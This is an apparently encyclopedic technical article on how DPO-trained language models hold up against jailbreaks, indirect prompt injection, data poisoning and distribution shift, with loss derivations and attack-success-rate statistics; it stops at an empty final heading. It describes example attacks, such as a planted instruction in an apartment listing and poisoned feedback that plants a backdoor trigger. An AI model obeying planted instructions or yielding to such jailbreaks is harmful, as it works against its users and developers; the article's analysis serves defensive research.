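# Robustness of DPO-trained language models to adversarial prompts and distribution shift

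## How DPO trains a model, and what an adversarial prompt is

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. An annotator reads a prompt with two possible responses and marks the better one. Training then makes the marked response more probable relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was then the most successful way to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Developers use DPO to teach models to write in a particular style, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

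Robustness is how well the trained behaviour holds up on prompts unlike the training data. Some prompts differ by accident, because users raise subjects or use wording that the dataset doesn't contain, which is a case of distribution shift. Others are adversarial, meaning that somebody designed them to make the model misbehave. DPO minimises the average loss over a fixed dataset, which doesn't guarantee a low loss on the worst prompt a person could send.

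### Preference pairs

Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose").

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly ordinary way of building the pairs. Li and colleagues used more than 100,000 of them to train Index-1.9B-Chat, a small Chinese and English model from the video company Bilibili. For writing tasks, they sampled responses from the model and used a separate scoring model to sort them into better and worse. For instructions with constraints, such as a length limit, people built and labelled the pairs by hand. In the safety pairs, the preferred response is a refusal. Li and colleagues first considered refusals written by people, but the model gave these such low probability that training towards them made it refuse too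 often and lose other skills. They instead used refusals that the model produced under a special system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation).

Nothing else in DPO marks a request as forbidden. There is no list of banned topics, only pairs in which the refusal won.

### The older method: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. The developers keep a frozen copy of the resulting model, called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. We write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of every token (word or piece of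 a word) in the response. The product is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so the formulas use its logarithm.

The first of the two main stages fits a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. Annotators supply choices and not scores, so the developers need an assumption to connect the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

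$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the annotator prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring response about an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable.

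In the second stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Without some restraint this goes wrong. The reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, so the policy can drift towards strange responses that happen to score well, or collapse onto one high-scoring answer. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

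$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the training data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average log-ratio between the two policies, taken over responses that the trained policy produces. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. Beta ($\beta$) sets the penalty per unit of divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the reference policy a "behavioral prior" because it keeps the trained model close to one that already wrote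 plausible language.

Classic RLHF requires four models in memory at once, compared with two for DPO, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

The penalised objective has an exact solution on paper, and Rafailov and colleagues found a use for it. Take one prompt. Maximising reward minus penalty is the same as minimising

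$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it in turns the quantity above into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy: the reference policy, with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the whole rescaled.

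A small beta lets the policy move far from the reference policy for a modest gain in reward. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The optimal policy picks the better response 73% of the time when beta is 1, and 99.995% of the time when beta is 0.1.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

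$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, depends on the prompt alone, so both responses in a pair carry the same amount of it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the term cancels. What remains is a formula for the annotator's choice that contains the optimal policy and the reference policy and no reward model at all. Put the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

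$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $g(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response, the change in its log-probability from the reference policy. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if less. Beta times the log-ratio is the response's implicit reward, and the DPO margin $m$ is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. The derivation dropped a term that depends on the prompt, so implicit rewards can rank two responses to the same prompt, but comparing them across prompts means little.

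Training is now ordinary classification on a fixed dataset, with no sampling from the model. Each step pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with the largest updates for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. This simplification did not visibly reduce average quality. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. The DPO model's summaries won about 61% of the time and the PPO model's won 57%.

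DPO and RLHF are equivalent in the sense that they have the same optimal policy, $\pi^*$. This equivalence requires that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the trained policy be flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$, and that the data be sufficient to determine $\pi^*$. A finite set of preference pairs on a finite set of prompts meets the last condition only approximately.

### One pair in numbers

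This example uses a beta of 0.1, as Li and colleagues did; Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5. At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are the same, so both log-ratios are zero, $m = 0$, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

Suppose that after some training the preferred response has gained 5 in log-probability over the reference policy and the rejected response has changed by −15. Then

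$$m = 0.1 \times \big(5 - (-15)\big) = 2, \qquad \sigma(2) \approx 0.881, \qquad -\log 0.881 \approx 0.127.$$

These are natural logarithms, so the preferred response is now about 148 times as probable as before and the rejected one about 3.3 million times less probable. Spread over a response of 300 tokens, a drop of 15 makes each token only about 5% less probable. With beta at 1, a gap of 2 between the log-ratios would have given the same loss as the gap of 20 does here.

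### Rewordings, jailbreaks and prompt injections

People use "adversarial prompt" loosely, for situations that differ in who is attacking whom, if anyone is.

A prompt perturbation changes a prompt's wording, spelling or format without changing its meaning. For example, one user types "What is the capital of Australia?" and another types "whats the captial of australia". Both should get the answer Canberra. If the second user gets Sydney, the model has failed even though nobody attacked it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes failures that occur outside adversarial use.

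A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user, acting as the attacker, gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. For example, suppose developers have trained a homework tutor to give hints and withhold final answers. A pupil claims to be the teacher and says he needs to check the answer key, and the tutor gives it to him. The worry is usually about more harmful content than homework answers, but in those cases too the user is trying to get output that the developer does not want the model to give.

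In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. The attacker plants an instruction in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. In a mild example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), someone asks an AI system to research apartments, and one listing contains an instruction to choose that listing regardless of the user's preferences. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the attack is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases that exploits a similar flaw.

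The distinction matters for training because the model should refuse a jailbreak, but with the apartment listing it should carry on with the user's task and ignore the planted sentence. A model could refuse every dangerous request and still obey that sentence, since "Recommend this apartment" is an innocent request when the user makes it. The two attacks can share techniques, though. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can plant jailbreak-style text in a document, so the wording alone may not reveal which attack is under way.

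Writers use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. The developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that some people write it when they mean jailbreaking. The NIST taxonomy uses the term more broadly than the definition above, to cover both "direct" prompt injection, where the attacker is the user, and "indirect" prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party. Only the indirect kind counts as prompt injection here.

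### Measuring an attack

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack works. If 12 of 200 attempts to extract a forbidden answer succeed, the ASR is 6%. An automatic judge usually decides whether each attempt succeeded, and it can be wrong.

Real attackers try more than once, so ASR@k counts an attack on a test case as successful if any of $k$ attempts works. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, ASR@10 would be 40% and ASR@100 over 99%. Actual attempts are not independent, since some test cases resist every attempt and others fail on the first, so ASR@k usually rises more slowly than this. Even so, an ASR is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

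Whether the attack responds to the defence matters even more. A static attack is fixed in advance, and is typically a published list of prompts that once worked on some other model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries a prompt on the model under test, looks at the result and revises the prompt. People can do this by hand or automate it with search algorithms, reinforcement learning, or methods that use the model's gradients, which require access to its internal workings.

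In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the defences, Spotlighting, uses markers to show which text the model should trust. Static attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

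The gap is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several prompt-injection defences. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the average ASR was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rise was 11.5 percentage points. These figures and the earlier ones come from different defences, models and attack budgets, so they are not directly comparable. An ASR depends on the attack as much as on the model, so it gives only a lower bound on how often an attacker could succeed.

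### Attacks on the training data

In all the cases so far, the prompt changes while the model's parameters stay fixed. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters by controlling part of the training data. Label flipping is a restricted form of data poisoning in which the attacker can alter only the labels. In a preference pair, that means swapping the preferred and rejected responses.

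If an annotator swaps the labels of the pair worked out above, whether by mistake or on purpose, the margin changes from 2 to −2, the loss rises from 0.127 to 2.127, and training pushes the policy towards the worse response.

Researchers use "robust" both for methods that tolerate flipped labels and for methods that withstand jailbreaks, but evidence that a method does the first doesn't show that it does the second. A model trained on clean labels can still be jailbroken by a prompt unlike anything in its data. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that combines the two problems. The attacker poisons the human feedback used in training to plant a backdoor, a word or phrase that later works as a jailbreak on any request.

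## Average loss and worst-case loss

A low average DPO loss means the policy ranks most training pairs correctly and by a comfortable margin, but its loss on a few pairs can still be large. Statisticians define risk, or expected loss, in several ways, which differ in the inputs they cover and in whether an adversary chooses those inputs.

### Four kinds of risk

Write $z = (x, y_w, y_l)$ for a preference pair and $\ell(z) = -\log \sigma(m(z))$ for its DPO loss, where $m$ is the DPO margin. The empirical risk is the average over the $n$ training pairs, and it is the quantity that DPO minimises:

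$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i)$$

The population risk is the average over all the pairs that the same data collection could have produced:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(z)\big]$$

$P$ is the distribution that generates the training data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how a typical dataset is generated. A prompt is drawn from some distribution of prompts, the supervised fine-tuned model writes two responses, and an annotator chooses between them with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. Nobody can compute $R$ exactly, but a developer can estimate it from pairs held back from training. $P$ need not resemble what users type, and is even less likely to resemble what attackers type.

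The distributionally robust risk is the largest average loss over all distributions close to the training data:

$$R_\rho = \sup_{Q:\, D(Q, \hat{P}) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(z)\big]$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the empirical distribution, which gives each training pair a weight of $1/n$, and $D$ is a measure of distance between distributions. The distributions within the radius $\rho$ form the ambiguity set, and "sup" means the largest value over that set (strictly, the least upper bound), as if an adversary picked the worst distribution. Training that minimises $R_\rho$ is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand.

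The adversarial risk lets the adversary alter every prompt separately:

$$R_\epsilon = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\Big[\sup_{x':\, d(x, x') \le \epsilon} \ell(x', y_w, y_l)\Big]$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the altered prompt $x'$ is from the original. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) gives this definition for a general loss, which is replaced here by the DPO loss. The two responses stay the same, so the definition makes sense only for alterations that leave the preferred response better than the other. Adding a false claim of authority to a forbidden request meets this condition because refusing is still right, but changing the request into a harmless one does not.

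Adversarial risk is a special case of distributionally robust risk. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) proves that, for classification error, adversarial risk equals the worst-case risk over all distributions reachable by moving each input at most $\epsilon$. The more common transport-based ambiguity sets limit only the average distance moved, so the adversary can leave most inputs unchanged and move a few a long way. Robustness over these sets is therefore the stronger requirement, according to *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018).

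The robust risk depends heavily on the radius. At radius zero, the adversary cannot move any weight, so the robust risk equals the empirical risk. If the radius of a transport-based set is large enough, the adversary can put all the weight on the single worst input, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes.

### Ten bad pairs in ten thousand

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, of which 9,990 have a loss of 0.02 and 10 have a loss of 5. A loss of 0.02 corresponds to a margin of about 3.9, and a loss of 5 to a margin of about −5. In terms of the Bradley–Terry model, the policy gives the preferred response a 98% chance of winning in the good pairs and a 0.7% chance in the bad ones. The empirical risk is

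$$\frac{9{,}990 \times 0.02 + 10 \times 5}{10{,}000} \approx 0.025.$$

Now let an adversary move 10% of the weight from any pairs to any others in the dataset. This is a total variation distance of 0.1, the kind of distance that Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use for a robust version of DPO. The adversary's best move is to take the weight from the good pairs and put it on the ten bad ones, whose share rises from 0.1% to 10.1%:

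$$0.899 \times 0.02 + 0.101 \times 5 \approx 0.52$$

That is about 21 times the empirical risk. An attacker who can choose any single pair will choose one of the ten and cause a loss of 5, or 200 times the empirical risk.

The table shows how far each of these distributions is from the dataset under three common measures. The chi-squared divergence is the sum of $(q-p)^2/p$ over the pairs, where $p$ is a pair's old weight and $q$ its new one.

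| Distribution over the pairs | Share of the ten bad pairs | Average loss | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset itself | 0.1% | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% of the weight moved | 10.1% | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 10 |
| All the weight on the bad pairs | 100% | 5 | 0.999 | 6.9 | 999 |

A radius of 0.1 therefore means different things in different methods. An attacker who always uses the worst pairs is very far from the dataset by any of these measures. A KL ambiguity set would need a radius of 6.9 to include that attacker, and at that radius the robust risk equals the largest loss in the dataset.

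The 10,000 losses don't determine the adversarial risk, which depends on the losses on prompts near the training prompts. Suppose 500 of the well-learned prompts each have a nearby rewording on which the loss is 5, and no other rewording raises any loss. The adversarial risk, here averaged over the training pairs, is then about 0.27, while the empirical risk is still 0.025. Detecting this difference requires searching for the rewordings.

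### Reweighting the dataset versus moving beyond it

In the total variation example, the adversary changed the weights of existing pairs and added no new ones. With KL or chi-squared divergence and a finite radius, an adversary can only reweight existing pairs. The KL divergence of a distribution $q$ from the dataset distribution $p$ is the sum of $q \log(q/p)$ over all pairs. If a pair isn't in the dataset, its $p$ is zero, and any positive $q$ makes the divergence infinite. The same is true of chi-squared divergence, which also divides by $p$. Kuhn and colleagues give the general condition under which a divergence limits the adversary to existing pairs.

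As a result, the worst average can't exceed the largest loss in the dataset (5 in the example), however large the radius. A jailbreak that appears nowhere in the data doesn't affect the robust risk, even if it would give a loss of 8. This is because the set is centred on a finite sample. A KL set around the true $P$ could give extra weight to any prompt with a nonzero probability, but developers have only the sample. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, objected more generally that sets of this type leave out too many relevant distributions.

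*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses an even narrower set. It applies a chi-squared set only to the annotators' preferences and assumes that the prompts and responses are reliable, so it does not cover changes in the prompts.

Total variation can be used with or without restricting the adversary to the existing data. In the unrestricted form, the adversary may move 10% of the weight to any pair, however far it is from the existing ones. The DPO loss has no upper limit, so the worst case over all conceivable pairs may be infinite and therefore useless to a developer. Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature uses the restricted form, as the example did.

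A Wasserstein distance allows new pairs but charges for them according to how far away they are. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand. The distance is the least total cost of reshaping one pile into the other:

$$W_c(Q, \hat{P}) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z, z') \sim \gamma}\big[c(z, z')\big]$$

The cost $c(z, z')$ is charged per unit of weight moved from $z'$ to $z$. The "inf" means the smallest value over all transport plans $\gamma$ that turn $\hat{P}$ into $Q$. The destination $z$ doesn't have to be in the dataset.

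For example, suppose that 1,000 of the well-learned pairs, with 10% of the weight, teach refusals. Suppose that adding some phrasing absent from the dataset to any of their prompts moves the prompt a distance of 2 and raises the loss on that pair to 8. Moving all 1,000 pairs requires a radius of $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, so a Wasserstein set of that radius contains a distribution with an average loss of about 0.82. A radius of 0.1 allows half of these pairs to move, which gives an average loss of about 0.42. No KL or chi-squared set contains either distribution.

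The cost function determines which changes to the data count as small. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use the squared distance between prompt embeddings, the model's internal vector representations of text. They assign an infinite cost to changing a response pair, so each pair stays with its prompt. An altered embedding may not correspond to any text a person could type. A jailbreak that wraps a request in several pages of fiction could also lie far from the original embedding, even though a human reader would see the same request. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise warns that the transport cost may not match human judgements of similarity.

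Jian and Yang also point out that if every move has the same cost, the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation. So an uncertainty set based on a transport distance can include new prompts, but it needs a good cost function to include the relevant ones at a reasonable transport cost.

### The argument from average loss to vulnerability

The case for doubting a low DPO loss as evidence of security runs as follows:

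1. DPO minimises an average loss over a fixed dataset.
2. A low average is compatible with a high loss on prompts that are rare in the dataset or absent from it.
3. An attacker chooses the prompt, and can choose one of these.
4. Therefore a low DPO loss gives no assurance against attack.

That DPO minimises an average is true by definition, although the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get the largest updates. The push on each pair's margin is proportional to $1 - \sigma(m)$, a factor of about 0.99 for a bad pair in the example and 0.02 for a good one. The ten bad pairs are 0.1% of the data and get nearly 5% of the total push. Still, the factor can never exceed 1, so a few bad pairs cannot dominate training in a large dataset. If training minimised the largest loss instead, they would get all of the push. (Some researchers argue that DPO already contains a form of DRO, a claim that belongs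 with the robust versions of the method.)

Because losses are never negative, a low average limits how much can go wrong on prompts in the dataset, even rare ones, but not on prompts absent from it. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so with an average of 0.025, at most 360 of the 10,000 pairs can be wrong. The limit on any single pair is much weaker. One pair could have a loss of almost 250 if all the others had losses close to zero.

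The formula has no term for prompts absent from the training data, so no such limit applies to them. Training affects the policy's behaviour on these prompts only because the same parameters produce all of its responses. Even if we knew the population risk exactly, we could infer little about the loss on a rare prompt. A prompt that makes up one in a million of the population, with a loss of 5, adds only 0.000005 to the average.

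Security differs from ordinary reliability because an attacker chooses the prompt. If users sent prompts at random from $P$, a failure on one prompt in a million would rarely matter. But an attacker has no reason to sample from $P$ or from the developer's test attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that the model read through its tools. The second rate is about 75 times the first, so a developer who averaged over direct attacks alone would have greatly underestimated the risk from hidden ones.

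Averaging over settings can hide just as much. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's older model Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards.

A bad prompt may exist and still be hard for an attacker to find. This is probably the best reason to resist the argument in a particular case, but how hard the prompt is to find is an empirical question. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to find such prompts against most of the defences they tried.

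Although a low loss is not evidence of security, a particular DPO-trained model may still be hard to attack. Showing that a model is vulnerable requires attacking it.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try many times. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is $1 - (1-p)^k$. With a 0.5% chance per attempt and 800 attempts,

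$$1 - 0.995^{800} \approx 0.98.$$

A model that behaves properly 99.5% of the time would fail almost certainly against a script that sends 800 prompts.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is most plausible when the attacker repeats the same kind of attempt at the same request. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, success rose with the number of attempts roughly as the formula predicts. For most of the models, the average across requests rose more slowly because a small share of requests had extremely low chances of success.

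Very different situations can therefore produce the same average success rate of 0.5%. Suppose a test has 1,000 requests. If each attempt at any request has a 0.5% chance of success, 800 attempts per request will succeed at least once on about 98% of the requests. If attempts always succeed on five requests and never on the other 995, the average for one attempt is also 0.5%, but 800 attempts per request will succeed on only those five.

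Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a method of prediction. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1. Attempts are independent only once the request is given. For a large number of attempts $N$, the share of requests that survive all of them is then approximately

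$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the model, the attack, the requests and the judge. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, four times as many attempts will halve the share of requests that survive. With 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with over 85% less error than a simpler baseline.

Feng and colleagues also found that the attack that works better on the first attempt isn't always better on later ones. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text started behind a more sophisticated one but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. A comparison based on a single attempt can therefore rank models or attacks in the wrong order.

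Prompt injections show the same slower rise. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The formula can also underestimate the success rate, since an adaptive attacker learns from failed attempts and later ones may be more likely to succeed.

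### How much of this is specific to DPO

Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based RLHF optimise averages, as DPO does. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over example responses. Reward-based RLHF optimises an average over preference pairs in its first stage and over prompts in its second. With any of these methods, a policy can do well on average and still behave terribly on a prompt that makes up a millionth of the data.

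DPO still differs from RLHF because its stored responses often come from an earlier model. Xu and colleagues list this mismatch between the learned policy and the policy that produced the data as a further kind of distribution shift. The mismatch concerns the responses, however, and RLHF has the same problem as DPO with prompts that are absent from training.

Models also do better on new prompts than the loss guarantees. Jian and Yang trained small models with ordinary DPO on preference pairs derived from a dataset of emotional text, then replaced words in the test prompts with synonyms. The share of pairs ranked correctly fell from 86.9% to 83.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 88.8% to 87.8% for Llama-3.2-1B. The models had evidently learned something more general than the training prompts.

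Jian and Yang sorted the examples into six groups by similarity. With the original wording, Qwen got only 77.8% right in its worst group, 9 points below its average. That gap is larger than the drop caused by the synonyms, which was less than 4 points. The synonyms also simulated ordinary variation in wording, whereas an attacker would search for the replacements that do the most damage.

A developer can also add attacks to the dataset, where they count towards the average. Suppose we add 1,000 pairs with jailbreak prompts to the 10,000 in the example, and the policy starts with a loss of 5 on each. The empirical risk rises from 0.025 to about 0.48, and the new pairs get 83% of the total push on the margins. Minimising the average is then a reasonable way to make the model resist those jailbreaks. It still doesn't guarantee resistance to other kinds, which is why adversarial training involves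 repeatedly searching for new ones.

Simon Willison wrote on his weblog (2026) that the labs' training against prompt injection does appear to make attacks much harder, but that 6,000 failed attempts give no guarantee against somebody with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 0.05% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, another 6,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. This calculation covers only attackers who use the same methods as those who failed.

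Finally, even a low loss on the prompt an attacker uses doesn't ensure a safe answer. The DPO loss measures how the probability of the preferred response has changed relative to that of the rejected one, and the model may write neither. Suppose that beta is 0.1, the preferred response is a refusal, and the reference policy gives that exact refusal a probability of one in a million. Training could leave this probability unchanged and reduce the log-probability of the rejected response by 39. The margin would be 3.9 and the loss 0.02, as in the good pairs above, yet the model would almost never produce that refusal. Conversely, a model can be safe while its loss is high, because the loss starts at 0.693 on every pair even if the reference policy already refuses every dangerous request.

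## What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

Averaging is only one reason a low DPO loss can mislead. Even on a single training pair, very different policies can have the same loss, and some of them make the preferred response far less likely than it was before training.

### The gradient and its fading weight

Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. The loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and its slope with respect to the margin is

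$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big] = -(1 - \sigma(m)) = -\sigma(-m).$$

The reference policy stays fixed, so the margin changes only through the policy's own log-probabilities. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

The weight $\sigma(-m)$ gives wrongly ranked pairs the largest updates. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when $m = 0$. It falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and to 0.018 at a margin of 4, over 96% below its initial value. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weight.

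Log-probability is measured in nats, and a response that loses one nat becomes about 2.7 times less likely. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 4 is a gap of 40 nats between the two log-ratios. A larger beta makes the gradient fade at a smaller gap.

The weight never quite reaches zero, however, so the loss has no minimum at any finite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that when annotators always prefer one response to another, the optimal policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta. This is because the Bradley–Terry model can represent certainty only as an infinite difference in reward. Real datasets often contain such preferences, since a pair with only one label appears unanimous even if only 80% of annotators would choose the preferred response.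 Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF is less affected in practice because its reward model tends to underfit such data, which keeps the rewards finite.

### Same loss, different policies

Each row of this table describes a possible result of training on one pair, with beta at 0.1.

| Change in preferred response (nats) | Change in rejected response (nats) | Margin | Loss | Preferred response compared with before |
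|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −35 | 4 | 0.018 | about 148 times as likely |
| 0 | −40 | 4 | 0.018 | equally likely |
| −10 | −50 | 4 | 0.018 | about 22,000 times less likely |

Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities changes neither the loss nor the weight $\sigma(-m)$. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They note that both probabilities can easily fall during training, since fine-tuning tends to erode what the model learned earlier. Once the gap between them is wide enough, the loss does almost nothing to raise the preferred response's probability again.

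*C2-DPO* (2025) points out that the DPO loss places only one constraint on the two unknown probabilities in each preference pair. The solutions therefore form a line, and at one end of it both probabilities are zero.

Log-probabilities can also fall much further than they can rise. A preferred response with a probability of 0.1 can gain at most 2.3 nats before reaching certainty, but there is no limit to how many nats a response can lose. For that pair to reach a margin of 4, the rejected response would have to lose at least 37.7 nats. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that a rejected probability close to zero gives the lowest loss regardless of the preferred response's probability.

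### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so if both responses in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely. The DPO loss depends only on the two responses in the pair, so it is the same whether the probability moves to a good paraphrase or to something harmful.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset holds a single comparison, in which *a* beat *b*. Any policy that gives *b* zero probability and *a* some probability minimizes the DPO loss, regardless of how much probability *c* gets. A policy that gives *a* and *c* probabilities of 0.5 each therefore minimizes the loss, although *c* is the worst response and is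 five times as likely as under the reference policy.

This policy also does worse than the reference policy it started from on the objective from which DPO is derived, which is reward minus a KL penalty. Its average true reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference policy, and the penalty lowers its score further. With beta at 1, the policy that maximises this objective would choose a 59% of the time, b 36% and c 5%. DPO's equivalence to RLHF fails here because one comparison is too little data to determine the optimal policy.

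### Likelihood displacement

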